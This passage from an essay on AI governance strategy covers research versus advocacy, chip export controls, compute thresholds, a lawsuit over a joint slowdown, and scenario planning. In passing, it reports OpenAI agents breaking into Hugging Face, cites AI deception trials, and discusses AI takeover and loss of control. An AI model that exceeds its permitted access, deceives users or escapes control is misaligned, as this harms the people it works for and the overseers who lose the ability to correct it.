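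The results of the trials made little difference to which messages cities adopted. Cities adopted 30% of the messages that clearly worked and 25% of those that had no effect or a negative one. The experts whom DellaVigna and colleagues surveyed had expected 47% and 11%. Adoption depended much more on whether the city already sent a similar message before the trial. Cities adopted the new wording in 14 of the 21 cases where they did, but kept only 6 of the 52 messages that were new.

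DellaVigna and colleagues favour organisational inertia as the explanation. A letter that already goes out every month needs only new wording, but for a new letter somebody has to set up and run the sending process. The same gap appears between messages within a single city, so differences in how well cities are run cannot fully explain it. The messages that cities adopted produced about a third of the improvement they would have had from adopting every message that worked. When asked what would help most, city staff ranked priority from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

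### What carries over to AI

Inertia probably carries over best, because it doesn't depend on what the evidence is about. Several of the AI measures that Wagstaff lists became law as parts of larger bills that Congress was going to pass in some form anyway, including the annual defence authorisation acts and the law that renews the aviation regulator's powers. A researcher who wants companies to test for a new danger may likewise do better to propose adding a test to an existing standard than to propose a new institution. This favours small changes, however, and some of the largest proposals, such as an international agreement to slow AI development, have no existing process to attach to.

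The advice to report sample sizes also applies to experiments on AI models. An official who reads "The model deceived its user in 12 of 200 trials" gets some sense of how much was tested. This advice doesn't help with estimates of the chance that humanity loses control of AI, because there is no sample to report.

The effect on Brazilian mayors is harder to apply to AI policy. At the session, mayors could learn what reminder letters had done elsewhere, and a mayor can have such letters sent without asking a legislature. Nobody can test a treaty on superintelligence by applying it to half the world and comparing the results, and a legislator who is persuaded to support one still needs the agreement of hundreds of colleagues and another government. Experts also disagree about whether some AI policies would do good or harm, while there was no such doubt about the letters. Since the American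 cities adopted only 27% of the simple changes they had already tested, governments are unlikely to adopt AI research more readily in normal times.

Incidents can give an issue the priority that city staff said was missing. Orpheus's meetings took place when few congressional offices had a settled view of AI. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions after its agents broke into Hugging Face this summer. A bipartisan bill would let regulators slow, restrict or shut down a dangerous AI system, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The safety groups that back the bill were briefing Congress before the incident. ControlAI, for example, has briefed more than 100 members and staff since mid-2025. Briefings that seem to achieve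 nothing may therefore help later, if staff remember whom to call.

### Inside AI companies

People inside AI companies have published much less about how research reaches their executives. Some of the most direct testimony comes from Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, a safety research group outside the companies. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a summer 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, quotes Shlegeris as saying that five years ago, preventing AI systems from pursuing the wrong goals seemed to require deep new insights. Shlegeris now thinks that a list of about 40 measures, none of which seems very hard, would probably deal with much of the problem, but has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies have "the time/appetite to do". The essay also cites another Redwood researcher's sketch of roughly today's situation,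 in which perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place.

This resembles the problem in the American cities, where staff knew what worked and nobody had made it a priority. But two outside researchers are thin evidence about several large companies. The filters inside a company may also differ from those in a ministry. An executive who has spent years in machine learning is unlikely to reject a memo for containing a percentage. Anthropic's public risk report was vaguer about the company's research speed-up than the confidential version, so findings may lose more detail on the way to outsiders than on the way to a company's own leaders. The harder question in a company is probably whether a finding justifies delaying a release, and a clearer summary wouldn't settle that.

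### Leaving out the main risk

Experts sometimes choose not to mention the most important point, so it is missing before anyone writes a summary. In 2023, Orpheus usually listed loss of control among other dangers and rarely made it the main point. In hindsight, Orpheus would probably have emphasised it more.

The head of CeSIA describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed a public call for "red lines" on AI. The submission referred repeatedly to a shared understanding of unacceptable risks but named none, not even cyberattacks. The organisations wanted to start a discussion with officials, and feared that those who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole submission. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, pushed for the risks to be named, and finally sent its own submission. CeSIA had itself removed the page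 about risks from its website to look more institutional, which its head now considers a mistake.

Nobody knows how common this is. *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* claims that many think tanks almost never mention extinction risk to policymakers in plain terms. CeSIA searched 1,534 written submissions to a UN dialogue on AI and found that 518 mentioned "cyber", 15 "superintelligence" and one "takeover". Many of these organisations may not be worried about a takeover, so the count is better evidence of what officials read than of what the writers left out.

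Advocates have understandable reasons for being vague. Leahy and Gabe summarise what they have heard from many people who would like AI progress to stop. These people think stopping is infeasible, so they campaign for something smaller, and they fear that stating their full view would make others take the smaller proposal less seriously. They avoid outright lies but choose carefully what to say. Lack of time is another reason. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* points out that people with the power to regulate have far less time than those who think about policy, so advocates rely on shorthand and avoid using up a meeting on arguments about vocabulary. The head of CeSIA still thinks it can make sense to hold back in a first meeting if the recommendation doesn't depend on understanding catastrophic risk.

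If the recommendation does depend on it, vagueness can produce the wrong policy. An official who has heard only about terrorists using AI to design a weapon may support checks on who can use a model, but those checks do little about a model that acts against its own developer. In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares adds that arguments chosen because they sound acceptable don't quite make sense, since the speaker doesn't think they are the main ones. Listeners may conclude that the speaker is confused or not being honest, and look for a better source.

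MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argues that tone also matters, because people treat a concern as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it. In an online discussion of how experts speak to officials, one participant doubted that this was a big effect, saying they knew nobody who lacked the courage of their convictions for this kind of reason. Another replied that very few people consistently speak with such courage when the stakes feel high.

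The best evidence that plain speaking can work comes from ControlAI's campaign in Britain. Staffers and MPs told the group that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", and the group would not have learned they were wrong if it had followed their advice. By mid-May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers it had briefed had signed, and by February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had.

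The statement is fairly easy to sign, though, because it attributes the warning about extinction to Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads, so a signatory doesn't have to vouch for the risk personally. Signatories also call for "binding regulation" of the most powerful systems without having to say what the regulation would require. And the one-in-three figure covers only lawmakers who agreed to a meeting. The campaign shows that a group can name the risk without ruining its standing with politicians, but it doesn't show how many of the signatories would vote for a costly law.

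The right wording may also depend on the audience. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) favours talking to the public about nearer harms, such as harm to jobs, relationships and mental health. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* accepts that the extinction argument worked on parliamentarians but considers it the wrong way to build public pressure. It also cites experiments with 10,800 British and American participants, where stories about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about more immediate harms. This weakens one argument for staying silent about extinction, which is that the subject distracts people from problems they already have.

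A speaker can honestly start with jobs in a public speech and with loss of control in a minister's office if they are willing to discuss both in either place. García Martínez's rule is not to make an argument that others can't repeat, because politicians eventually notice when a group has told their colleagues something different.

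## Whether more research or more advocacy is needed

Most people who work on AI governance in the United States do research. Groups that mainly try to persuade politicians, such as ControlAI, are a small part of the field. Some advocates think this balance should be reversed, because decision-makers already have usable guidance and ignore it. If they are right, another study of an open question would change very little, and paying people to visit legislators would be a better use of the money.

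### Counting researchers and advocates

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, makes this case in *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), a series of seven posts. He estimated that the United States had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time AI governance researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

Green-Lowe found the people through organisations' websites and LinkedIn, and sorted them mostly by job title. A "fellow" or "policy analyst" counted as a researcher, and a "communications director" as an advocate. Managers and support staff counted as part researcher and part advocate, depending on what their organisation did. The estimate leaves out government employees, most professors, technical safety researchers, and groups that mainly recruit people or raise money.

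Job titles are a rough guide, since a policy analyst may spend much of the week in congressional offices. To adjust for this, Green-Lowe assumed that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it as professionals. That gives about 180 researchers to 65 advocates, still nearly three to one. The choice of whom to include matters about as much. Green-Lowe left out the center's own staff of ten, who expected to lose their jobs, and 22 people at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Counting the ten as advocates would lower the original ratio to 3.1, while counting the 22 as researchers would raise it to 4.0. Green-Lowe also made snap judgements about who works on AI governance and shares the list of names only on request, so outsiders can't easily check the figures. Still, the errors would have to be very large to bring the ratio near one to one.

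The ratio alone doesn't show that the field has too many researchers. For that, Green-Lowe argues that research helps mostly by making advocates more effective, so its value depends on how many advocates there are. A surveyor is much more useful to a crew of a thousand builders than to a crew of two. A simple model makes the argument more precise:

influence = A × R<sup>b</sup>

Here, A is the number of advocates, R is the number of researchers, and b measures how much research improves each advocate's work. For a fixed number of people, influence is greatest when there are b researchers for every advocate. If b is one half, quadrupling the number of researchers doubles each advocate's effectiveness, and the best split is two advocates per researcher. Moving to that split from the one in Green-Lowe's figures would roughly double the field's influence. The existing split would be best only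 if b were about 3.6, which is hard to believe because doubling the number of researchers would then make each advocate about twelve times as effective.

But the model leaves out officials, funders and company staff who use research directly, as Open Philanthropy did with Cotra's timelines report. It also treats all influence as good, even though more advocates for a harmful policy would do more harm.

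Green-Lowe also ranks work by how many steps it is from changing the incentives of AI companies.

| Steps away | Kind of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Government action | Passing a law that penalises reckless developers |
| 1 | Advocacy | Giving a legislator a question to ask at a hearing |
| 2 | Drafting | Writing the text of a model bill |
| 3 | Commentary | Arguing about how high a legal threshold should be |
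| 4 | Theory and prediction | Estimating how much AI will raise productivity |

Work at any step has an effect only if other people complete the steps between it and the government. Green-Lowe puts most governance research three or four steps away from the government. A 73-page RAND report on whether AI could cause human extinction, for example, mostly recommends further research and doesn't say who in government should do what. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe calls policy ideas "orphaned" if nobody has worked them out in detail or championed them in politics.

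Many of the knowledge gaps Green-Lowe found in Congress could be filled without research. In December 2024, people in at least five offices were very surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws don't cover people who work for AI developers. One member of the House didn't know that people can't simply read a large language model to see how it works. A short conversation can fill either gap. Still, the number of steps is a poor measure of importance. A four-step study showing that a popular bill would make a catastrophe more likely could be worth more than a hundred meetings in support of the bill.

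Green-Lowe had a personal stake in the argument. Most of the large funders of AI safety had turned the center down, and it later closed for lack of money. A former employee reports that it held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years and got three offices to accept changes to draft bills, but says nobody really knows how much it achieved. The center had hired too quickly and lacked technical expertise, and the former employee gave these mistakes more weight after talking to people who knew the funders. The closure may show that funders undervalue advocacy, or only that they had doubts about this group.

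### The argument that political will is the bottleneck

In mid-2026, the head of CeSIA took up Green-Lowe's figures in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. The essay describes political will as the progress of individual policymakers through four levels:

- **Level 0:** aware that serious people think there is a big problem
- **Level 1:** convinced that AI poses an existential risk
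- **Level 2:** actively pushing for safety
- **Level 3:** pushing for safety even at some cost or without allies

The head of CeSIA estimates that at least a third of the policymakers they have met at international forums are not yet at level 0. The US Congress is further along. By mid-2026, 40 members had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control, and the number was doubling roughly every five and a half months. At that rate, a majority would have done so by about autumn 2027. But discussing the subject only puts a member at level 0 or 1, and the essay counts roughly three at level 3.

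A reader suggested an eight-level scale that separates private concern from public statements. It would be easier to use because outsiders can count public statements but can only guess what a politician thinks in private.

The essay reports a search of 1,534 submissions to a UN dialogue on AI, which found one mention of "takeover", 32 submissions that discuss biological risks and 15 that use the term "artificial general intelligence". The search matched exact words, so it missed people who made the same point in other words. A reader who had Claude check the submissions found 108, or 7%, that raised loss of control or something similar. The head of CeSIA then reviewed 64 submissions flagged for concern about AI pursuing its own goals and found that only about nine framed that concern in terms of extinction or human disempowerment. The conclusion that few submissions mention existential risk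 still holds, but the count for "takeover" alone badly understates how many people are worried about losing control.

The head of CeSIA also argues that AI companies don't follow the safety practices they already know about. SaferAI, a group that rates how well companies manage risk, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that adopted all the best practices found among its rivals would score 59%. The ratings date from 2024, so companies may have improved since then. They give some support to both sides. Advocacy could help close the gap between 35% and 59%, since that requires no new ideas, but the remaining 41 points may need more research because no company has practices that others could copy.

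Governments are slow as well. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, to stop people buying the parts of a dangerous virus, is a fairly cheap measure that experts have recommended for years. The US government's AI Action Plan mentions it, but screening was still not compulsory in mid-2026. Companies that oppose regulation also get more access to officials than civil society does. In 2023, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society.

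In an essay, the head of CeSIA favors having at least as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three times as many. CeSIA does this kind of advocacy, and its head tells readers to discount the argument accordingly. Some of the essay's evidence also suggests that advocacy takes a lot of effort to change minds. Long doorstep conversations are among the most effective methods of persuasion known, but in one study, ten minutes of talk moved people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. The essay concludes that policymakers need to hear the same message many times from independent people, and that funders shouldn't reject a group for repeating what another group says. If that is right, a few dozen more advocates might not achieve much.

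### Whether advocates know what to ask for

Critics reply that advocates need something sound to advocate, and that research supplies it. One of Green-Lowe's readers pointed to the *AI 2027* scenario, which the US vice-president read. Most of the work on it was research. Green-Lowe replied that the scenario itself is an advocacy document, with the research on separate pages for anyone who wants to check it, and that most researchers never write an advocacy document to go with their research.

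Another reader thought the scenario's creators should now spend more time meeting with the 100 to 1,000 most important people in policy, but warned that an ordinary lobbyist couldn't give a good answer when an official asks why programmers don't just code in the goals they want. The best advocates may be people who have done years of research, which would make it harder for funders to shift staff between research and advocacy just by changing what they pay for.

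The essay concedes that industry lobbyists all want less regulation, while AI safety advocates often disagree about what to demand. It suggests that agreeing on a common demand may matter more than which demand they choose. This is reasonable for measures that hardly anyone thinks harmful, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities before release. It is much less reasonable for a pause or export controls, because it is unclear whether they would do more good than harm. If advocates united behind a harmful policy, the result would be worse than if they had remained divided.

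A mistaken law may also be hard to undo. Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI in 2025, takes superintelligence fairly seriously but fears that a bias towards action would lock in bad rules. The head of CeSIA replies that if the chance of an AI takeover is about 50%, doing nothing is far more dangerous than passing a bad law.

This reply is only partly convincing. Suppose a sound law would cut the risk by a fifth and a mistaken one would raise it by a fifth. The law would then change a 50% risk to 40% or 60%, and a 5% risk to 4% or 6%. In both cases, passing the law reduces the expected risk only if it is more likely to be sound than mistaken, so a high risk doesn't show that the law is a good idea.

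A high risk matters if the law also has ordinary drawbacks, such as delaying useful products. Suppose those drawbacks are as bad as one extra percentage point of risk, and the law has a 70% chance of being sound. In expectation, it then lowers a 50% risk by 4 points, which far outweighs the drawbacks, but it lowers a 5% risk by only 0.4 points, which does not outweigh them. Two people can therefore disagree about the law because they disagree about the risk, the law's quality, or both. Advocacy might change their minds about the risk, but someone needs to study the law to resolve a disagreement about its quality.

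Early strategy may be wrong in other ways. Some of the essay's readers doubted that existing practices would be enough, and one suggested that today's safety tests might stop working on AI systems that keep learning after release. The head of CeSIA replied that people would find out by implementing the practices. Incident reports and outside tests produce evidence about whether stronger measures are necessary, and companies have little reason to volunteer that evidence. This is a good argument for measures that gather information, but a weaker one for a law that requires a particular safety method, because the law may still be in force after the method is outdated.

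Informed people also disagree about the risks themselves. The essay acknowledges that the AI researcher Yann LeCun and many economists reject its view, but its scale has no level for people who have heard the argument and aren't persuaded. After a summit in Delhi, Ball reported that officials in global policy circles had heard about AGI and often dismissed it as an American imperialist idea. More meetings might not change their minds. The head of CeSIA answers that their distrust is a reason to employ advocates who are independent of American companies, and points out that Ball changed some minds in Delhi, though Ball had a report with him when he did so.

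Research can also help advocates choose what to say. According to a professional advocate who commented on the essay, a trial by Social Change Lab with about 3,500 people tested how descriptions of eleven harms from AI affected their willingness to act. Job losses were the harm people raised first on their own, so an advocate who relied on opinion polls might well have started with them, but the description of job losses was one of the least effective at getting people to act. Reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did.

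The head of CeSIA doesn't want research to stop, and says they would like to fund work that might prove the essay wrong. Both sides could agree that some proposals are ready for advocates and others aren't. Screening of DNA orders has been ready for years. Researchers still need to work out what a pause would do, and what different forms of international agreement would do, though someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 could reasonably start campaigning before that work is done.

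### Two ideas that became policy

Governments have adopted at least two ideas that AI strategy researchers helped develop. One is to control exports of advanced chips. The other is to give AI developers legal duties if they train a model with more than a certain amount of computation.

Saif Khan's career is the best-documented link between research and the chip controls. After writing the CSET papers on the chip supply chain, he worked on technology policy at the White House and later advised the Secretary of Commerce. The papers favoured controls on the equipment for making advanced chips, and in October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of both the equipment and the chips to China. The ideas could have reached the people who wrote the rule through Khan, but his career doesn't show how much of the rule came from the papers. A researcher who joins the government can also bypass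 Green-Lowe's steps, since he doesn't need an advocate to carry the work there.

The link between research and policy is less clear for compute thresholds. In July 2023, the paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, by 24 researchers at universities, AI companies and think tanks, proposed training compute as a first, imperfect test of which models to regulate. Three months later, President Biden ordered companies to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The order cites no research, so the timing only suggests that the paper influenced it.

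Both ideas gave officials something definite to do.

| | Chip export controls | Training-compute thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The US Commerce Department | Regulators, and developers above the threshold |
| Lever | The power to refuse an export licence | Duties to report, assess risks or publish safety plans |
| Measurable quantity | Mainly a chip's processing performance | The number of operations used in training |

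An official can apply either rule without knowing when transformative AI will arrive. But companies can see how to stay below a numerical limit. The 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded both a performance limit and a limit on how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with slower data exchange, and a year later the department dropped the data-exchange limit.

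The chip controls still exist, but they have changed direction several times. In November 2023, the government began requiring licences for sales to companies headquartered in China even if they take delivery elsewhere, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. In April 2025, the Trump administration halted exports to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet the American limits, but it reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security loosened the rules further. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the bureau would consider licence applications for certain chips case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

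After approval, exports of the H200, one of Nvidia's most powerful chips, had so far been "minimal", a Commerce Department official told Congress on 14 July, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China was also deciding case by case which chips to let in. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, when Chinese-made chips already dominated the local market. Ord feared this kind of result, but these reports don't show how far the controls caused it, because China might have wanted its own chip industry anyway.

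In November the government tightened export controls again with a 132-page rule on sales to data centres abroad, which is meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips there to train advanced models (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Exporters will also need new licences to sell advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned in a scandal that had increased concern that China could rent Nvidia's chips in South-East Asia, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

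The next day, Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping powerful AI chips to China (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). The same week, Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) showed how many sales the government had approved. A committee report highlighted four Chinese companies, all on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to China's armed forces. A government that tightens and loosens the controls this often may get the worst of both policies, because China has a strong reason to build its own chips but can still buy some American ones in the meantime.

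Compute thresholds have also had mixed success. President Trump revoked Biden's order on taking office in January 2025, so the federal reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce the risks. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. The head of CeSIA thinks it entirely plausible that the law will lead to no meaningful penalties unless AI risk becomes a bigger political issue. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

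A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate as training methods improve. If algorithms become 200% more efficient each year, as they have recently, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two thirds annually. After three years, a model that once needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is below both the European and the Californian thresholds. The laws would still cover the largest new models, but could miss smaller ones as capable as those that worried legislators in 2023. Keeping the thresholds useful therefore takes continuing research on what models of each size can do and enough political interest to change them.

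### When companies agree to slow down

Some obstacles remain even when executives are persuaded and have a proposal to consider. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together and put more effort into safety. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. By the standards of the CeSIA essay, this was a remarkable success.

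Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the United States. They argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs don't object if a company slows down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026) or if companies ask Congress or the White House for regulation (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

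Companies find it hardest to slow down alone. In a July statement cited in the lawsuit, senior employees of several leading AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals without making the world much safer. If the companies slow down together, each loses less, but they risk breaking the law.

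Amodei had foreseen the problem and wrote in his essay that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies need not wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work on safety, as Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports. Altman's approach works for anything a company can do alone, such as testing its own models more thoroughly, but it is riskier for an agreement among companies about how fast to develop AI.

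The lawsuit may fail, because the plaintiffs must show that public statements of support amount to an agreement. Even so, better research on the dangers of moving too fast wouldn't make a joint slowdown legal, and persuading more executives to endorse one in public could give plaintiffs more evidence. Advocates can lobby for a waiver or for a law that slows every company down, but only the government can provide either. Until it does, or a court rules for the companies, their lawyers have good reason to tell them not to discuss a joint slowdown with competitors.

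## Planning for several futures at once

Decision-makers often have to act before anyone can answer the questions their choice depends on. A government that must decide this winter whether to give AI companies an antitrust waiver can't delay until it knows when transformative AI will arrive, or whether China would slow down too. Strategy researchers have several methods for advising them. In some, researchers assume answers to the uncertain questions and plan for one future in detail. In others, they test options against many futures and look for a robust one, which does acceptably well in most of them even if it is best in few. Building capacity was a robust option for the agency in the earlier example.

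### Assuming that AI arrives in a world like today's

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, proposed nearcasting as a way to choose what to fund even when it is unclear whether an action would help or harm. Nearcasting means answering strategic questions on the assumption that transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's. The name comes from nowcasting, such as estimating who would win an election held today.

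A nearcast begins with a specific actor in a specific situation. Karnofsky imagined an AI company called Magma, whose leaders have good reason to think they could build transformative AI within about a year. Magma trains its models roughly as companies did in 2022, by having people approve or disapprove of what the models do. It can also delay a release by 6 to 24 months for safety without a less careful rival releasing a similar system first. The researcher then asks what Magma should do to avoid building a dangerous system, when it should release its AI, and what it should use the AI for. Finally, the researcher relaxes the assumptions to see which advice changes.

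The method produces advice for somebody who can act on it. It also suits the case where preparation matters most, which is transformative AI coming soon. The assumption of a familiar world is then roughly right, and people will have little time to think once events begin. If transformative AI comes later, repeating the exercise every few years at least shows how the advice changes. Karnofsky considered this a better way to learn from experience than most of what the field had, though still not a good one, and he expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects afterwards.

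Much of the advice depends on how long Magma can wait. OpenAI's pause this summer lasted two weeks, and even the low end of Magma's range is thirteen times as long. Anyone nearcasting now should probably repeat the exercise with a delay of a few weeks, which would rule out any safety measure that takes a year to develop. Karnofsky also pointed out that a familiar world with transformative AI a year away implies a very sudden change, and thought this was a main way reality would probably differ from the scenario.

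The assumption behind nearcasting takes less imagination than it did in 2022. *Foundational beliefs* puts a 50% chance on superintelligence by the end of 2030 and argues that, with timelines this short, we already know a great deal about the world it would arrive in. Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, has told Wiblin that people who want to help can start on plenty of concrete safety work, whereas they once had to be theorists or persuaders. But someone who expects transformative AI in 2050 gets little from a nearcast, because the companies, training methods and governments may all be different by then.

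### Combining uncertainties into scenarios

In 2024 the research group Convergence Analysis argued that neither AI experts nor professional forecasters had predicted AI reliably, and that researchers should therefore also practise scenario planning. In its simplest form, this has four steps:

1. Choose the uncertain features of the world that matter most to the decision.
2. Give each feature a few possible values.
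3. Combine the values into scenarios.
4. Judge how each strategy would do in each scenario.

For example, three dates for artificial general intelligence (in about 5 years, in about 20, or not in the foreseeable future) and three levels of difficulty for alignment make nine scenarios. Considering the date and the difficulty together can change the advice. Somebody who thinks alignment is very hard would want AI to arrive in 20 years rather than 5, but if alignment is easy, the same person might prefer it sooner because its benefits would come sooner.

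Planning with scenarios is difficult because their number grows quickly as features are added. When Hua and Belfield studied how well European competition law would hold up as AI develops, they chose five features, which combine into 486 scenarios. They examined each feature mostly on its own, which left most of the combinations unexamined. Kilian and colleagues listed 14 features, which produce more than 15 million scenarios. A person who judged one a minute, day and night, would need almost 29 years to get through them all. Kilian and colleagues asked experts for forecasts of each feature and used a computer to find four typical combinations. That made the problem manageable, but the four scenarios can't be more reliable than the expert forecasts behind them, and doubts about such forecasts were a main reason for planning with scenarios.

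Convergence Analysis considers scenario planning and forecasting complementary. If a strategy works in some scenarios and fails in others, the planner knows to ask for a forecast of which scenarios are more likely.

### One policy in five futures

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has used this method to produce a list of policies. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote five scenarios for advanced AI after consulting experts and working through combinations of uncertain features. For the centre's *AI Preparedness*, evaluators then scored more than forty measures for Europe on urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance across the five scenarios, and the centre kept twenty.

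One of the twenty is a single European capital market. Europe now has 27 national sets of rules on matters such as insolvency, which make it harder for investors in one country to fund a company in another. In 2023, European companies received only 6% of the world's venture capital for AI startups.

| Future | What happens | How a single capital market would help Europe | The centre's judgement |
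|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress slows, and AI spreads widely | Businesses could pay to adapt and install existing systems | Valuable, but less urgent |
| Big AI | A few companies control the best systems | Europe could fund alternatives to foreign providers | Critical |
| Arms Race | The United States and China compete over AI | Countries with their own AI industry have more room to manoeuvre | Critical |
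| Diplomacy | An incident or strong evidence of danger leads governments to negotiate | Europe would bring technical capacity to the talks as well as rules | Important |
| Takeoff | AI fully automates its own research | Europe could raise money quickly | Essential |

The measure counts as robust because it helps in every row. A ban on publishing the weights of AI models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, would not be robust. It might prevent some misuse in Takeoff, but in Plateau it would take away the cheap models that Europe's businesses rely on, and in Big AI it would strengthen the companies that Europe wants alternatives to.

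The table doesn't show when the measure would take effect. The centre rates a single capital market as politically hard and difficult to carry out, since governments would have to give up long-established national rules. If Lifland and colleagues are right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, Takeoff could be over before the new market opens, and the measure would fail in one of the futures where Europe needs it most. Hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, another of the twenty measures, should take effect much sooner.

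An official also can't easily adopt just a few of the measures. The centre warns against this because many of them depend on each other. A jointly run European AI laboratory, for instance, needs the special zones for data centres that another measure would create. The centre helps by marking six measures as very urgent, but two of them, the capital market and the data centre zones, are large undertakings on their own.

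### Working backwards from a safe end state

A theory of victory describes a safe end state and a route to it. Convergence Analysis recommends judging strategies by whether they lead to such a state as well as whether they prevent particular disasters, because it is easier to plan towards one outcome than to avoid many. A theory of victory should be plausible, guide action and describe a state that can last.

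The last condition is very demanding, because even small annual risks accumulate. A 1% chance of an AI catastrophe each year would add up to 63% over a century, and a 0.1% chance would add up to almost 10%.

A later essay in the same series, also from 2024, considers three theories. The first is a moratorium, in which countries agree never to develop AI beyond a certain point. The second is an "AI Leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system or AI-assisted agency with the power to keep everyone safe. The third is defensive acceleration, speeding up protective uses of AI until they stay ahead of threatening ones.

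A funder can ask which theory a proposal serves. Technology for checking what a data centre is doing would support a moratorium and perhaps a Leviathan, while faster vaccine development supports defence. Some proposals would advance one theory at the expense of another, and the essay suggests that if few proposals serve several theories, it may be better to concentrate on one. That would require choosing the right theory, and each has a serious weakness. A moratorium requires more international coordination than countries have ever achieved. A mistake in building a Leviathan could be permanent. For defence, it is hard to predict which uses of AI will favour defenders. One reader added that a moratorium on large data centres would eventually have to cover personal computers, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous system needs.

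### Nine visions and what they agree on

*Strategic Visions in AI Governance* compares nine high-level visions of how to reach a world with powerful AI safely. Delaney, Kostylew and two colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, judge each vision against three dangers: a takeover by misaligned AI, a war caused by competition over AI, and a small group using AI to gain power over everyone else.

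BlueDot's *Visions of Victory*, part of an online course, distinguishes the visions by how far governments rather than companies control AI, and by whether its development is centralised or spread out. A single government project would be at one extreme on both, and many competing companies at the other. Delaney and colleagues rate every vision red, yellow or green on each danger and on feasibility, and they describe the ratings as subjective. A feasibility rating is useful because the safest vision on paper may be one that no government would attempt. A vision can also do well on one danger and badly on another. A single project, for example, has no domestic rival to hurry it, but it puts enormous power in a few hands.

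Readers can work through the comparison in either direction. They can start with the cruxes, such as how fast AI will progress and how much it will change the balance of power between countries, then choose a vision based on their answers and adopt the policies that suit it. Or they can start with the policies and keep those that suit most of the visions.

Better cybersecurity at AI developers is useful under almost every vision. A stolen model destroys the lead if the plan is for one country to stay ahead, and a thief outside an international agreement can undo the agreement. The value of a larger American lead over China depends more on the vision. A larger lead makes sense if the United States intends to reach powerful AI first and use its lead to be careful, but it looks less valuable if the aim is to keep an international balance of power, since a country that is falling behind has more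 reason to be afraid. An official can therefore pay for security now, but should choose a vision before trying to widen the lead.

This is one of the more usable results in AI strategy research, but the count depends on how researchers divide up the visions. *Strategic Perspectives on Long-term AI Governance*, an earlier project, distinguished 15 perspectives rather than nine. If a researcher splits one vision into three similar ones, the policies that fit it are counted two more times, although nothing in the world has changed. A reader who thinks only two of the nine visions are feasible should also give the other seven very little weight.

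### Eight worlds for Washington

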